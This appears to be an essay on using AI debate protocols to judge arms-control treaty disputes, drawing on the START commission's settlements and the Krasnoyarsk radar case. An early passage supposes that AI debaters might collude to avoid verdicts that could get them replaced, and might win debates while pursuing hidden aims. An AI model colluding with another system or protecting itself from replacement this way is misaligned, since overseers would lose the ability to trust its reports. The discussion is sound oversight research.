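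Inspectors would check the number of warheads on missiles. Suppose a state says that each of its 400 missiles carries one warhead, when 100 of them carry more. Ten random inspections, the yearly maximum for such counts under New START, have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one missile carries extra warheads, the chance is one in 40. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch large violations than small ones, and they don't work at all if the accused can keep inspectors out. A debater can make the most of limited access by choosing the right question, but it can't make up for a lack of access.

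A mathematics problem ends in a number that a computer can compare with the correct one. Some treaty disputes end in something almost as easy to check, such as the volume of a fuel tank. Others end in a judgement about purpose, such as whether a radar is "for" early warning or a net is "deliberate" concealment. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect when there is no objective answer, and Lechner and colleagues' result suggests that a few errors in the final judgement could also spoil the debaters' training. The protocol should therefore direct the debate towards measurements wherever the treaty allows it, and return questions of disputed purpose to the governments.

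Every experiment fixed its question before the debaters began. In Kenton and colleagues' study, some critics still attacked the wording, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In mathematics this was mostly quibbling, and it seldom won most of the judge's votes. But the SALT negotiators had left "heavy" undefined, so a treaty judge couldn't learn to ignore such objections. It would need a separate stage to settle what the terms mean before any debate about facts.

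### When neither side wants the truth

Debate also assumes that each debater wants to expose the other's mistakes. In the laboratory, scoring can create that incentive. In Kenton and colleagues' training, for example, every vote the critic won was one the solver lost. But governments in an arms-control dispute also care about trade, alliances, elections and the next treaty, and the same verdict can hurt both sides.

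Suppose a finding of violation would do ten points of political harm to the accused government, and three points to the accuser's government because it would wreck a new agreement that the accuser wants. The accuser's debater scores by winning, but its government would prefer it to lose. The accuser's government also chooses which files the debater receives, so it can leave out the decisive photograph. The judge would then answer "not shown", which would be correct on the evidence it had.

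The debaters might also collude without their governments' knowledge, for example if both had learned to avoid verdicts that could get them replaced. None of the experiments tested this. Kenton and colleagues split a fixed reward between the two roles, so the debaters couldn't increase their combined reward within a debate. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer and the critic agree and both win, but they were measuring the judge's accuracy, not collusion. A series of correct verdicts wouldn't rule out collusion, because a debater can argue well enough to win while pursuing some other aim, as Holland and colleagues show.

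Some researchers question whether debaters should oppose each other at all. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which competing debaters tell the judge nothing useful, and proposes rewarding both for supplying what the judge is missing. The human experiments count against the model's conclusion, because opposed debaters did help people in them. Shared rewards could still suit routine questions on which both governments want an accurate answer, such as whether a notification arrived on time. In a serious dispute, they would make it easier for the two governments to agree on a convenient falsehood.

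A protocol could add a third debater that belongs to neither state and scores by pointing out evidence that both sides ignored. This would help if the debaters colluded, but not if both governments had kept the same evidence out of the computer. Daily fingerprints of sensor data could reveal that a record was missing, but someone would still have to request it, and those two governments might be the only parties entitled to do so.

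Such silence isn't always a failure. A government may overlook a small violation to protect a treaty it values more, as seems to have happened with Russia's RS-24 missile in START's last years. If a protocol required a verdict in every such case, the verdict could harm both governments more than the violation.

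## Turning a dispute into a settlement: the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission

Under START, governments settled most compliance disputes without deciding who was right. They usually agreed on a new procedure, such as an extra measurement during inspections, and each side kept its opinion about whether the old practice had broken the treaty. The JCIC could not make findings, but its rules encouraged both sides to propose remedies early.

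### Deadlines and proposed remedies

Either side could call an ordinary session, and the other had 14 days to respond. The State Department's text of the JCIC protocol also provided for special sessions on urgent compliance concerns. The accused had seven days to respond and could delay the proposed date by at most ten days. In its request, the accuser could suggest a way to resolve the matter, such as a visit to the suspicious site, and the accused could accept it or suggest another. If they agreed on a method, they could skip the session. Otherwise, the session could last at most 30 days.

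The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the American commentary on these rules, explains that the negotiators had learned from earlier commissions. In the SVC, the Soviets had resisted holding a session on a single question, so the JCIC had to meet however short the agenda was. The 30-day limit was meant to prevent stalling. But the accused side could still refuse a visit, and the two sides had to agree on procedures for each one. These provisions also let the United States protect its own sensitive sites.

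After the Soviet Union broke up, the commission needed a way to bind five governments without all five attending. The United States and one other party could sign an agreement, and the rest then had 30 days to accept it or object. Silence counted as consent unless a signatory had ruled that out.

### What the commission produced

The JCIC recorded its results in three main forms:

- **Agreements** were signed texts that changed or added to the treaty's detailed rules. Agreement 2, printed in the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Agreements*, replaced one word in the Russian text and corrected a count of Soviet missiles from 60 to 66.
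- **Joint statements** carried the delegates' initials and usually recorded a shared understanding. One of those in the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* says where each side would drill holes in its training missiles, so that inspectors could tell them from real ones.
- **Coordinated plenary statements** were matching declarations that the delegations issued at the end of a session. Several of the settlements described below took this form.

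The numbering gives a rough measure of output. The later figures come from diplomatic cables in Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005) and Scoop's *JCIC-XXXII* (2008).

| By | Agreements | Joint statements |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 44 | 34 |
| June 2005 | 53 | 38 |
| July 2008 | 55 | 40 |

A separate series of joint statements on the boundaries of inspected sites had reached number 29 by July 2008, according to another cable published by Scoop. If the commission skipped no numbers, it produced 124 documents in 32 sessions, or about four per session, not counting the coordinated statements. This total doesn't show how many disputes the commission resolved, because a document that corrects one word counts as much as one that settles a dispute over missiles. The pace slowed after 2000, possibly because fewer problems remained or because the parties were cooperating less.

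### Aircraft, covers and garages

The United States declared the 1995 complaint about AN-12 aircraft resolved after Russia gave assurances through diplomatic channels that it was taking steps to stop flying American inspectors in them. Neither side needed to establish whether the flights had broken the treaty. At the same session, the United States dealt with an oversight of its own, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002). Russian inspectors had noticed that a mock-up of a Poseidon missile at a naval museum in Washington was missing from the treaty's list of display items, and the United States agreed to add it.

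Counting warheads was harder. Each warhead sits in a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. START let inspectors count these vehicles by looking at the front of a missile. The hosts could cover the vehicles to hide their design, but the covers had to allow an accurate count. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) quotes a 2005 State Department report stating that some Russian covers were too large to meet this requirement.

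The two sides settled the problem for the SS-25, a missile with one warhead, in May 2007. The US Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out the procedure:

1. Russia had demonstrated the cover at a missile base in February 2006, and both sides had signed a record of its measurements. It was 229 centimetres long, for example.
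2. At later inspections, the hosts would thread a wire cable through the rear part of the cover so that nobody could take it apart. The inspectors would seal the cable's ends.
3. The hosts would tie a cord to the same part and leave the ends hanging outside the cover. The inspectors would seal these too, so that they could see during their 15-minute examination that nobody had swapped the part.
4. The inspectors would measure the cover twice and check the seals after the hosts removed it.
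5. If the average measurements were within five per cent of those from the demonstration, the inspectors would write that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of re-entry vehicles.

The inspection form had a yes-or-no question about whether the missile carried too many re-entry vehicles. Under the settlement, inspectors added an asterisk and explained in a note what they had been able to check. Russia kept its covers without the United States having to say that they had been legal.

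Russia had a similar complaint about the American Trident II, a submarine-launched missile that could carry up to eight warheads under the treaty. The US Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) describes nearly the same solution. After a demonstration in Georgia, the Americans agreed to measure how far the top of the cover stood above the missile's third-stage motor. If the distance was within three centimetres of the agreed figure, the Russian inspectors would also write "indirectly confirmed".

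Gottemoeller said in 2010 that the two sides had resolved a dispute over movements of Russia's SS-27 mobile launchers, but she did not say how. An earlier dispute about SS-25 launchers is better documented. START required each side to keep its mobile launchers in small declared areas, where satellites and inspectors could find them. Russia ran short of money for garages at two bases and housed 18 launchers in maintenance buildings elsewhere. In August 2000 the United States accepted this temporarily and said that the arrangement set no precedent. Inspectors could check the maintenance buildings and the unfinished garages at the same time, and the JCIC would review progress after about two years.

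The interim arrangement did not protect Russia from a later accusation, in the report that Heritage quotes, that its practice had "violated" the treaty. Washington also reserved its legal position in 1999, when it stated that it would not object to up to 20 launchers with training missiles at the Plesetsk test range. It withdrew that statement a year later. Such a reservation makes it easier to tolerate a practice, but the accused can't rely on the tolerance lasting.

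### Russia's charges in 1998

In late August 1998, Russian newspapers reported that Moscow had accused the United States of several violations, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged*. The United States had allegedly limited inspections of Trident II missiles, closed some buildings at a submarine base to inspectors, destroyed MX missiles improperly and repaired B-1B bombers at operational bases instead of repair depots. An American official replied that the United States believed it was complying. In October, Steven Steiner, the U.S. representative to the JCIC, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the former Soviet states had met START's limit on missiles and bombers more than three years early.

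The dispute over warhead counts was not settled until 2005. The bomber complaint may have concerned work that the United States had announced to the JCIC in 1996, when it said that safety problems had forced it to replace some covers at ordinary bases as well as at the repair facility. The dispute over the MX, also called the Peacekeeper, was still unresolved in December 2000. The United States said that only the missile's first stage fell under the treaty's rules for destruction, while Russia wanted the whole missile destroyed. When the parties signed an agreement that month on destroying Ukraine's SS-24 missiles in phases, the United States and Russia each restated their position on the Peacekeeper, so they could make progress on the SS-24 without conceding anything on the other missile.

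### "No alleged violation"

In July 2010 Gottemoeller, who had just negotiated New START, said that no dispute under the old treaty had ever become an alleged violation, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating*. Taken literally, this was wrong, because the State Department's 2005 report had used the word "violated" and Russia had made its accusations in 1998. Russia made more accusations in August 2010, in a report whose title began "The Facts of Violation by the United States" (Ford, 2010, *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis*). According to The Hindu, the report complained, among other things, that the Americans had withheld data from Trident II test flights on the ground that the missiles belonged to Britain.

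Gottemoeller was trying to win over senators who doubted that Russia would comply with a new treaty. Her narrower claim, that Russia had not cheated on START's central limits, has better support. Collina and Crail (2010) write in *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* that the 2005 and 2010 American compliance reports both found Russia within those limits. According to the 2010 report, several disputes were still unresolved when START expired. Gottemoeller called them minor and said they "went away" with the treaty.

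Russia persisted with one complaint, that the United States had violated START by converting five missile silos in California to hold missile-defence interceptors. New START allowed those conversions to remain but banned new ones, partly to answer the complaint. As with the SS-19 in the 1970s, the governments settled the matter by writing a different rule into the next treaty.

### The red box

The RS-24 case went further than the others because the commission's settlement allowed a missile that START seemed to forbid. In the early 2000s, Russia was retiring old missiles that carried several warheads each and replacing them with the Topol-M, or SS-27, which carried one. Moscow wanted to maintain its number of land-based warheads, and the only practical way was to put several on each Topol-M. But START barred both sides from increasing the number of warheads attributed to an existing type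 of missile.

Russia therefore needed a new type of missile. Under START, a missile counted as a new type if it differed enough from every previously declared type in at least one of several ways. Figures in *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007), an article on Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, show that the Topol-M narrowly failed to qualify. It counted as a variant of the older Topol, or SS-25.

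| Measure | Change needed for a new type | Change from Topol to Topol-M |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weight | 10% | 4.7% more |
| Length without front section | 10% | 3.2% less |
| First-stage diameter | 5% | 3.3% more |
| Throw-weight, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% | 21% more | About 20% more, with a first stage 6.8% shorter |

According to the article, the Topol-M was really a new missile, but the negotiators had written the definition to fit it closely so that it could pass as a variant.

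The RS-24, which first flew on 29 May 2007, was a Topol-M with a new front section and several warheads. Whether it counted as a new type depended on which earlier missile it was compared with. It could qualify against the Topol by carrying slightly more than the Topol-M did, but it could not qualify against the Topol-M on throw-weight, because its first stage was apparently the same length. The treaty refers to types declared earlier, which favours the comparison with the Topol, since the Topol-M was officially only a variant.

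Russia could also avoid the question for a while. START let a country call a missile a prototype and delay declaring its throw-weight and number of warheads until the missile had flown 20 times or entered service. The treaty was due to expire in December 2009.

Inspectors still had to be able to tell a new type from an old one, and the RS-24 looked like a Topol-M. The JCIC settled this on 5 December 2007, just over six months after the first flight. Under the US Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007), Russia would convert one Topol-M test launcher by changing its cables and electronics, mark it with paint and send the Americans a photograph. Canisters leaving the factory with an RS-24 inside would have a four-digit number on the left side and a removable front section painted red. The Americans, who monitored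 the factory gate, agreed that this was enough to recognise them.

The statements covered only the prototype, not how many warheads the RS-24 would carry or whether it was legally a new type. Podvig and Woolf think both governments knew that the missile could be considered a violation, and that Washington made a political decision not to pursue the issue.

### Useful flexibility or a tolerated breach

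Podvig and Woolf count the case as a success because the two governments accommodated each other within the treaty's text. The United States also gave up little. It had no plans to extend START, and it could have lost two more years of inspections in a quarrel.

But Podvig and Woolf also give the case against the settlement, which is that the breach was arguably militarily significant because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have. The dates weaken this argument, since the missile entered service in 2010, according to Defense Update, after START and its ban had expired. By then Russia could have put several warheads on a Topol-M under any name. The settlement mainly allowed Russia to start testing about two and a half years earlier. It was partly luck that the missile was not deployed sooner, because its chief designer had hoped to deploy it in 2009, while the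 ban still applied.

Critics of arms control worry more about the example such tolerance sets. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Russia's earlier violations foreshadowed its later ones, and complains that Washington kept to New START's limits despite them. Russia probably decided to develop the 9M729 before the RS-24 settlement, but the settlement might have encouraged Moscow to think that the Americans would not object to the flight tests that began soon after the red box.

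The published terms were also of little use to anyone else. An ally or a senator who read about red paint and cable boxes would not have learned that the dispute was about a ban on extra warheads.

### What a verdict would have done

A jointly inspected judge that acted only on charges would have had nothing to decide in 2007, because Washington did not want to bring one. But if a signal such as a test with too many warheads had opened a debate automatically, the judge would have had to decide whether the RS-24 was a new type.

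Either answer could have done harm. If the judge had found a violation, Russia would have had to give up a missile it was determined to build or leave START early, and the Senate would have demanded a response. If it had ruled that the missile was new, both countries could have used small changes in throw-weight to get around the ban on adding warheads. An answer of "not shown" would have been safer and perhaps more accurate, since Russia did not yet have to declare the decisive figure. But it would have drawn attention to a question that both governments preferred to avoid.

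### Four ways to combine findings and settlements

A protocol could use the judge in at least four ways. Each does some harm to the interests of third parties, such as allies and other treaty members, or weakens deterrence, which here means discouraging cheating through fear of exposure and its consequences.

| Design | What it gives up in deterrence | What it gives up for third parties |
|---|---|---|
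| Public verdict only | Least, if the verdict is right and somebody acts on it | They learn the result, but may lose the treaty if the loser leaves |
| Public verdict plus proposed remedies | Some, if a cheat expects only to be told to stop | They see the breach and the remedy, but may have no say in it |
| Confidential advisory finding | More, because only the rival learns of the breach | They may never hear of a threat to themselves |
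| Period for settlement before any finding | Most, if a cheat can keep what it gained | They may see the terms, but not whether there was a breach |

A verdict alone leaves the governments to work out a settlement just after one of them has lost in public. Proposed remedies would help, and AI systems might be good at finding them. In the SS-25 case, one system could have searched through combinations of seals, measurements and tolerances while another looked for ways to hide a second warhead from each combination. The debate experiments so far measured whether judges picked the right answer, so the ability of AI systems to design a workable remedy would need separate tests.

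The judge should give its finding before it sees any remedies, because otherwise it might choose the finding that is easiest to remedy. A remedy, like a stated reason, can reveal secrets. For example, an order to open the third bunker from the gate would reveal to the accused what the accuser had seen. The computer should therefore choose remedies from a pre-approved list too.

The computer could also look for a deal that neither government wanted to propose. In 2002 the Americans agreed to measure, each year, one missile canister of each variant on its mobile launcher, while reserving their view of what the treaty allowed. If one side would accept as few as one measurement and the other would allow up to three, a sealed computer could announce two without revealing either limit. But each government would be tempted to exaggerate its limit. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite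 proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can avoid this problem and still find every worthwhile trade.

With a confidential finding, both governments would know how strong their cases were before they bargained. This would have suited the dispute over Trident covers, where little was at stake for anyone else. It would be a poor choice for a dispute over a missile that threatened the accuser's allies, because the two governments could trade away the allies' safety without telling them. Publishing every finding after a fixed number of years would restore some of the deterrent that secrecy removes, although a government may care little about embarrassing its successors.

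Settling first is the best way to protect bargains such as the red box, but it can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that a violation is worth ten points to a government, which has a 50% chance of being charged. If every charge led to a guilty verdict and a 30-point penalty, the expected penalty would be 15 points, and cheating would not be worthwhile. If the government could always settle for a 12-point penalty and keep its gains, the expected penalty would be only six points, less than the violation is worth. This is a reason to insist that a settlement take away most of what a cheat gained. The United States insisted on this in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle.

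Most disputes should probably go through a settlement period, followed by a finding if the parties have not settled. Thirty days would be too short, since even the red box took six months, but without a deadline the governments could take seven years, as they did over Trident. A treaty could allow six months, with one extension if both parties agree. Both sides would deposit their evidence at the start, so that neither could use the delay to destroy it, and the accused would pause the disputed activity where possible. If the parties settled, they would publish the terms and the clause at issue, and other members would have 30 days to object, as they did in the JCIC.

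A charge that a state exceeded one of the treaty's central limits should lead to a public finding even if the two governments settle, because other countries base their own defences on those limits. This exception would sometimes prevent a settlement that both governments wanted. It would not have covered the RS-24 dispute, because the few test missiles involved did not threaten START's overall limit on warheads.

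## The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute, and the same case run as a machine debate

The RS-24 settlement never established whether Russia had broken START. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the Soviet Union admitted six years after the charge that its radar broke the ABM Treaty, so we can check how a judge should have ruled at each stage of the dispute. Soviet papers show that at least one official in Moscow had recognised the violation almost three years before his government admitted it.

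### The rule and the radar

Article VI(b) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* allowed new radars "for early warning of strategic ballistic missile attack" only along the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward. An agreed statement attached to the treaty limited other phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to a "potential" of three million, calculated as average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres. But it exempted radars for tracking objects in space and for verifying treaties. A powerful radar in the middle of Siberia could therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

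*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces the radar to a plan that the Soviet government approved in September 1979. The plan added several early-warning radars to the network, including one at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk, to close a gap in the north-east. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon explains that the builders chose an inland site because a legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had terrible weather and no infrastructure. Two former Soviet arms-control experts, Savel'yev and Detinov, wrote that defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff settled the internal debate on grounds of cost.

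Radars of this type had a transmitting antenna of 30 by 40 metres and a receiving antenna of 80 by 80 metres, in separate buildings. American newspapers put the radar's height at anything from 10 to 30 storeys, perhaps because they were describing different buildings. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, reported from a leaked American document that the site was more than 450 miles (about 720 kilometres) from the nearest border, with Mongolia. The antennas faced north-east, across well over 2,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, rather than towards Mongolia.

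According to the leaked document, a radar on the north-eastern border would have given six more minutes of warning. That is plausible, since a warhead travelling at seven kilometres a second covers about 2,500 kilometres in six minutes.

### The charge and the Soviet defences

An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, after the Soviets had been building it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner in the SCC, said that it broke the treaty and asked Moscow to stop work until the two sides had settled the matter. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space, including crewed Soviet spacecraft during takeoff and landing.

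Ellis had good answers. The radar closely resembled others that Moscow itself had identified as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in the Soviet warning network. American analysts had also calculated that, from its location, it could not observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing.

The Reagan administration also had a motive for pressing the charge. In March 1983 President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend American territory against missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not allow. Podvig and Woolf point out that accusing Moscow of breaking the treaty helped the administration answer SDI's critics. The charge was also true, and the administration stated it more firmly over time, calling the radar "almost certainly" a violation in its public report of 1984 and a definite one in February 1985.

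Podvig and Woolf, drawing on an interview with a former Soviet delegate, report that the Soviet side had to concede privately in the SCC that the radar was poorly suited to tracking objects in space. Soviet officials kept using the space-tracking defence in public, however. They also proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. The definition would only have mattered if the space-tracking defence was false, because a radar for tracking satellites could stand anywhere.

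### The counter-charge over Thule and Fylingdales

The United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, with phased-array ones. The Soviet Union objected that neither site was on the periphery of American territory.

The two foreign ministers argued about this in Washington in September 1988, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms-control official, said that the two sites had five radars in 1972, none of them phased arrays, and that the replacements had a potential far above three million. He said the Americans could have built them legally in Connecticut, but not in Greenland. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the treaty had accepted the existing sites and allowed their modernisation. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, offered to drop the complaint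 if Soviet experts could visit Thule and found no violation. Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say".

Shultz was right that a visit would not have helped, because both sides knew what stood at Thule and disagreed about what the treaty allowed there. Article VI(b) banned only future deployments, so it didn't apply to the old radars. Shevardnadze agreed that the treaty permitted modernisation but said using an old site for an ABM radar violated the treaty. The treaty's article on modernisation mentions only ABM systems and their components, so it may not cover early-warning radars. The text doesn't settle whether replacing an old radar with a much more capable kind counts as deploying a new one.

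Shultz also said that the two radars were far from America's borders. That supported his argument about the rule's purpose, since a radar in Greenland could hardly guide interceptors over Kansas, but it didn't help him on the rule's wording. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but the Soviets never got the United States to stop raising Krasnoyarsk in exchange for dropping that complaint.

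### What the radar could do

In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress tour the unfinished radar. The visitors confirmed that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty, and doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites. They largely agreed that it could not serve as a battle-management radar, which tracks incoming warheads and directs interceptors at them. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* added that the construction looked shoddy and that the few Soviets who discussed the radar privately called it an embarrassment. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says such tours showed that the Reagan administration had exaggerated Soviet capabilities.

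Many American politicians still believed in the battle-management theory. Twenty senators defended it in a letter to Reagan, printed with *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a July 1988 memorandum from Colin Powell, the national security adviser. They argued that the radar was ten times as powerful as those the United States had once planned for its own nationwide defence, that it stood near Soviet missile fields, and that Moscow would not have given up six minutes of warning without a military reason. According to Savel'yev and Detinov's account, Moscow gave up those minutes because building on the border would have cost too much.

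The radar's wavelength also counted against the theory. Podvig gives 1.5 to 2 metres for this type, compared with about a centimetre for the battle-management radar outside Moscow. A Soviet expert told the Americans in 1988 that a radar using such long waves could not work amid nuclear explosions. He had an interest in saying so, but Podvig and Woolf cite a 1985 National Journal article reporting that the CIA also doubted that the radar belonged to a missile defence. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) refers to "closing the final gap in coverage", which fits early warning better.

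Even for early warning, the radar mattered less than its size suggested. According to Podvig, the only American missiles that could have exploited the gap were Trident submarine missiles in the Pacific. They weren't suited to destroying Soviet missiles in their silos, so an American surprise attack was unlikely to start with them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued in March 1984 that a single huge, vulnerable radar was far from a new missile defence.

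Shultz had a better argument that the violation mattered. Large radars take years to build, so a ban on putting them inland meant that each side would see the other preparing a nationwide defence long before it was ready. Any large radar in the interior shortened that warning, whatever its builders intended. On this view, the violation was serious because it undermined the rule's purpose, and the senators didn't need to show that this radar could direct a battle.

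### What Soviet officials knew

On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a defence industry adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote an internal note about an accusation by Robert Gates of the CIA. Katayev (1986) accepted that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced the country's interior. He added that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations about monitoring space, which they disputed.

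Eleven months later six senior officials, including Shevardnadze and the defence minister, signed a paper for the Soviet leadership. The National Security Archive gives the text as *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. The six described the American charge, set out the counter-charge over Thule and Fylingdales, and listed ways to trade the radar away. They took no position on whether the radar was legal. But they called all the other American accusations biased and contrary to reality, which suggests they knew this one was harder to dismiss.

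Shevardnadze later said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". Since the people who chose the site knew what it was for, his remark may mean the military misled the politicians for a while. Such deception can't explain why the government was still denying the violation almost two years after Katayev's note.

### The price of dismantling

Moscow denied the violation but kept offering to do something about the radar, and over time it asked for less in return.

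| Date | What Moscow would do | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop building the radar | An end to the work at Thule and Fylingdales |
| By November 1987 (offered repeatedly) | Mothball the radar | The same for the two American radars, with both sides dropping their charges |
| November 1987 (internal option) | Suspend work for more than a year | Similar steps at Fylingdales, and talks about the American radars |
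| November 1987 (internal last resort) | Dismantle the equipment | Ten years in which neither side would leave the ABM Treaty |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the radar verifiably | Nine or ten more years of the ABM Treaty |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space centre and remove forbidden parts | American consent to keep the rest |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar | Nothing |

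Karpov made the July 1988 offer in public while still insisting that the radar was for space tracking. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* described the offer as a response to reports that Reagan might declare a "material breach", a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Such a declaration would have let the United States suspend some or all of the ABM Treaty. The threat may have affected the timing, but Soviet officials had put the same trade in writing eight months earlier.

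The threat was also weaker than it looked. Powell's memorandum shows that Reagan's advisers were split over declaring a breach, that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and that the government had no military response in mind. Some advisers warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look feeble.

The United States had more leverage over the next treaty, START. At the end of August 1988, after a week-long review of the ABM Treaty in Geneva, it announced that it would not conclude a START agreement while the radar stood. *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) added that even stopping construction completely would not be enough. According to Karpov, the Soviets had already stopped work in October 1987.

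Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, then proposed the space centre. Shevardnadze complained to Shultz that Moscow would have preferred to discuss this privately, but the American "uproar of accusations" had forced it to respond in public. Shultz would accept a space centre on the site if the radar was removed first. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for their next meeting records that the Soviets would remove the face of the transmitting antenna but wanted to keep its building. The Americans wanted both antennas and both buildings gone, because the Soviets could restore the radar much faster if the buildings were left standing.

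Karpov also suggested replacing the transmitting antenna with a dish. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Shultz that September, Nitze and Timbie noted that Article VI(b) did not mention phased arrays and that some dish radars could also give early warning. A dish would therefore not automatically have made the site legal.

The Soviet side conceded a year later, in September 1989, when Shevardnadze told the new American secretary of state, James Baker, that the station was an early-warning radar, that the Soviets had put it there for convenience and to save money, and that they would dismantle it. Gorbachev confirmed this in a letter to President Bush. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station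 Being Dismantled* reported the first signs of dismantling in late May 1990, about eight months after Gorbachev's letter.

### Setting up the debate

Suppose both governments had accepted a judge before the dispute and brought the case to it in early 1984. Washington would first have had to choose between its two charges. One was that Moscow was building an early-warning radar in a forbidden place, contrary to Article VI(b). The other was that the radar would direct interceptors in a nationwide defence, contrary to Article I. The evidence for one weakened the other, since the more the radar resembled known early-warning radars, the less it looked like one built to direct interceptors. The two charges are easily confused, as in Gertz's article, which reported both that the radar filled the last gap in Soviet warning of missile attack and that American analysts had ruled out early warning as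 its purpose.

The first charge was easier to prove, so the debate question would have been "Is the Soviet Union deploying a radar near Krasnoyarsk contrary to Article VI(b)?" The American debater would answer yes and the Soviet debater no. To win, the American debater would need to establish claim 1 below and either claim 2 or claim 3, because an early-warning radar was legal only if it was on the periphery *and* faced outward.

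| Claim | Fact to check |
|---|---|
| **1. The radar is for early warning** | |
| 1a. It has the same design as radars that Moscow calls early-warning radars | The size, shape and spacing of the antennas |
| 1b. It covers a gap in the warning network | The sector each radar covers, drawn on a globe |
| 1c. It is badly placed for tracking spacecraft | When a spacecraft from each Soviet launch site would come into view |
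| **2. It is not on the periphery** | The distance to the nearest border, once "periphery" has an agreed meaning |
| **3. It does not face outward** | The compass direction of the antennas |

A debate could have narrowed quickly to claim 1. The direction of the antennas was visible from space, so a Soviet debater would have wasted its turns by disputing it. It would have done better to argue that the radar lacked things an early-warning radar needs. A Soviet expert named Sidorov tried this in Geneva on 31 October 1988, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988). He listed six features:

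1. Its computers could not process large amounts of data in real time.
2. They could not cope with deliberate jamming.
3. Its signals were of a kind typical of space tracking.
4. It had no shelter against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.
5. It had no power supply of its own.
6. It had no link for passing on data in real time.

A good opponent would have pointed out that the radar was unfinished. Sidorov said it would take at least three years to convert it to early warning, and a Soviet colleague said it would take three or four years just to complete it. The builders could have added the missing parts while they finished the radar, so the absence of those parts was little evidence of what they planned. The American debater could then have asked whether the Soviet radar at Pechora, of the same type, had lacked the same parts when it was half built. Moscow had the records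 to answer that, and the judge would have had one narrow comparison to make.

The side with the right answer could also have lost the debate by making a careless argument. Robert Jastrow, an American space scientist whom Gertz quotes, said that the radar could not track Soviet space launches because the launch centre was hundreds of miles to the east. The Soviet launch sites are to the west, as a Soviet debater could have proved with any atlas. A judge that checks only one claim might then have rejected a true conclusion. The protocol could let a debater withdraw a mistaken argument before the final check, as long as the rest of its case doesn't depend on it.

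### Adding up the clues

No single clue under claim 1 proved what the radar was for, so the judge would have had to combine them. One way is to estimate, before looking at the evidence, the odds that the radar was for early warning rather than for tracking objects in space, then multiply those odds by the strength of each clue. A clue has a strength of 4 to 1 if it is four times as likely to turn up with an early-warning radar as with a space-tracking one.

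As an example with invented figures, suppose the judge starts at even odds and rates the matching design at 4 to 1, the gap in coverage at 3 to 1 and the poor view of spacecraft at 5 to 1. If the three clues are independent, the odds become 4 × 3 × 5, or 60 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If all three come from one source that the judge trusts only at 5 to 1, they count as one clue, and the probability is about 83 per cent.

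| What the judge counts | Odds of early warning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent clues | 60 to 1 | 98% |
| One source behind all three, worth 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The design alone, if the Americans had misjudged the antennas' direction | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent clues, against six independent Soviet ones worth 2 to 1 each | 60 to 64 | 48% |
| Three independent clues, against the six Soviet ones counted once | 30 to 1 | 97% |

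Real clues are often only partly independent. The gap in coverage and the view of spacecraft both depended on which way the antennas faced, so if American analysts had got the direction wrong, both clues would have failed. Washington learned little from the visit by members of Congress that it didn't already believe, but the visit was useful because it confirmed the direction without relying on American satellites.

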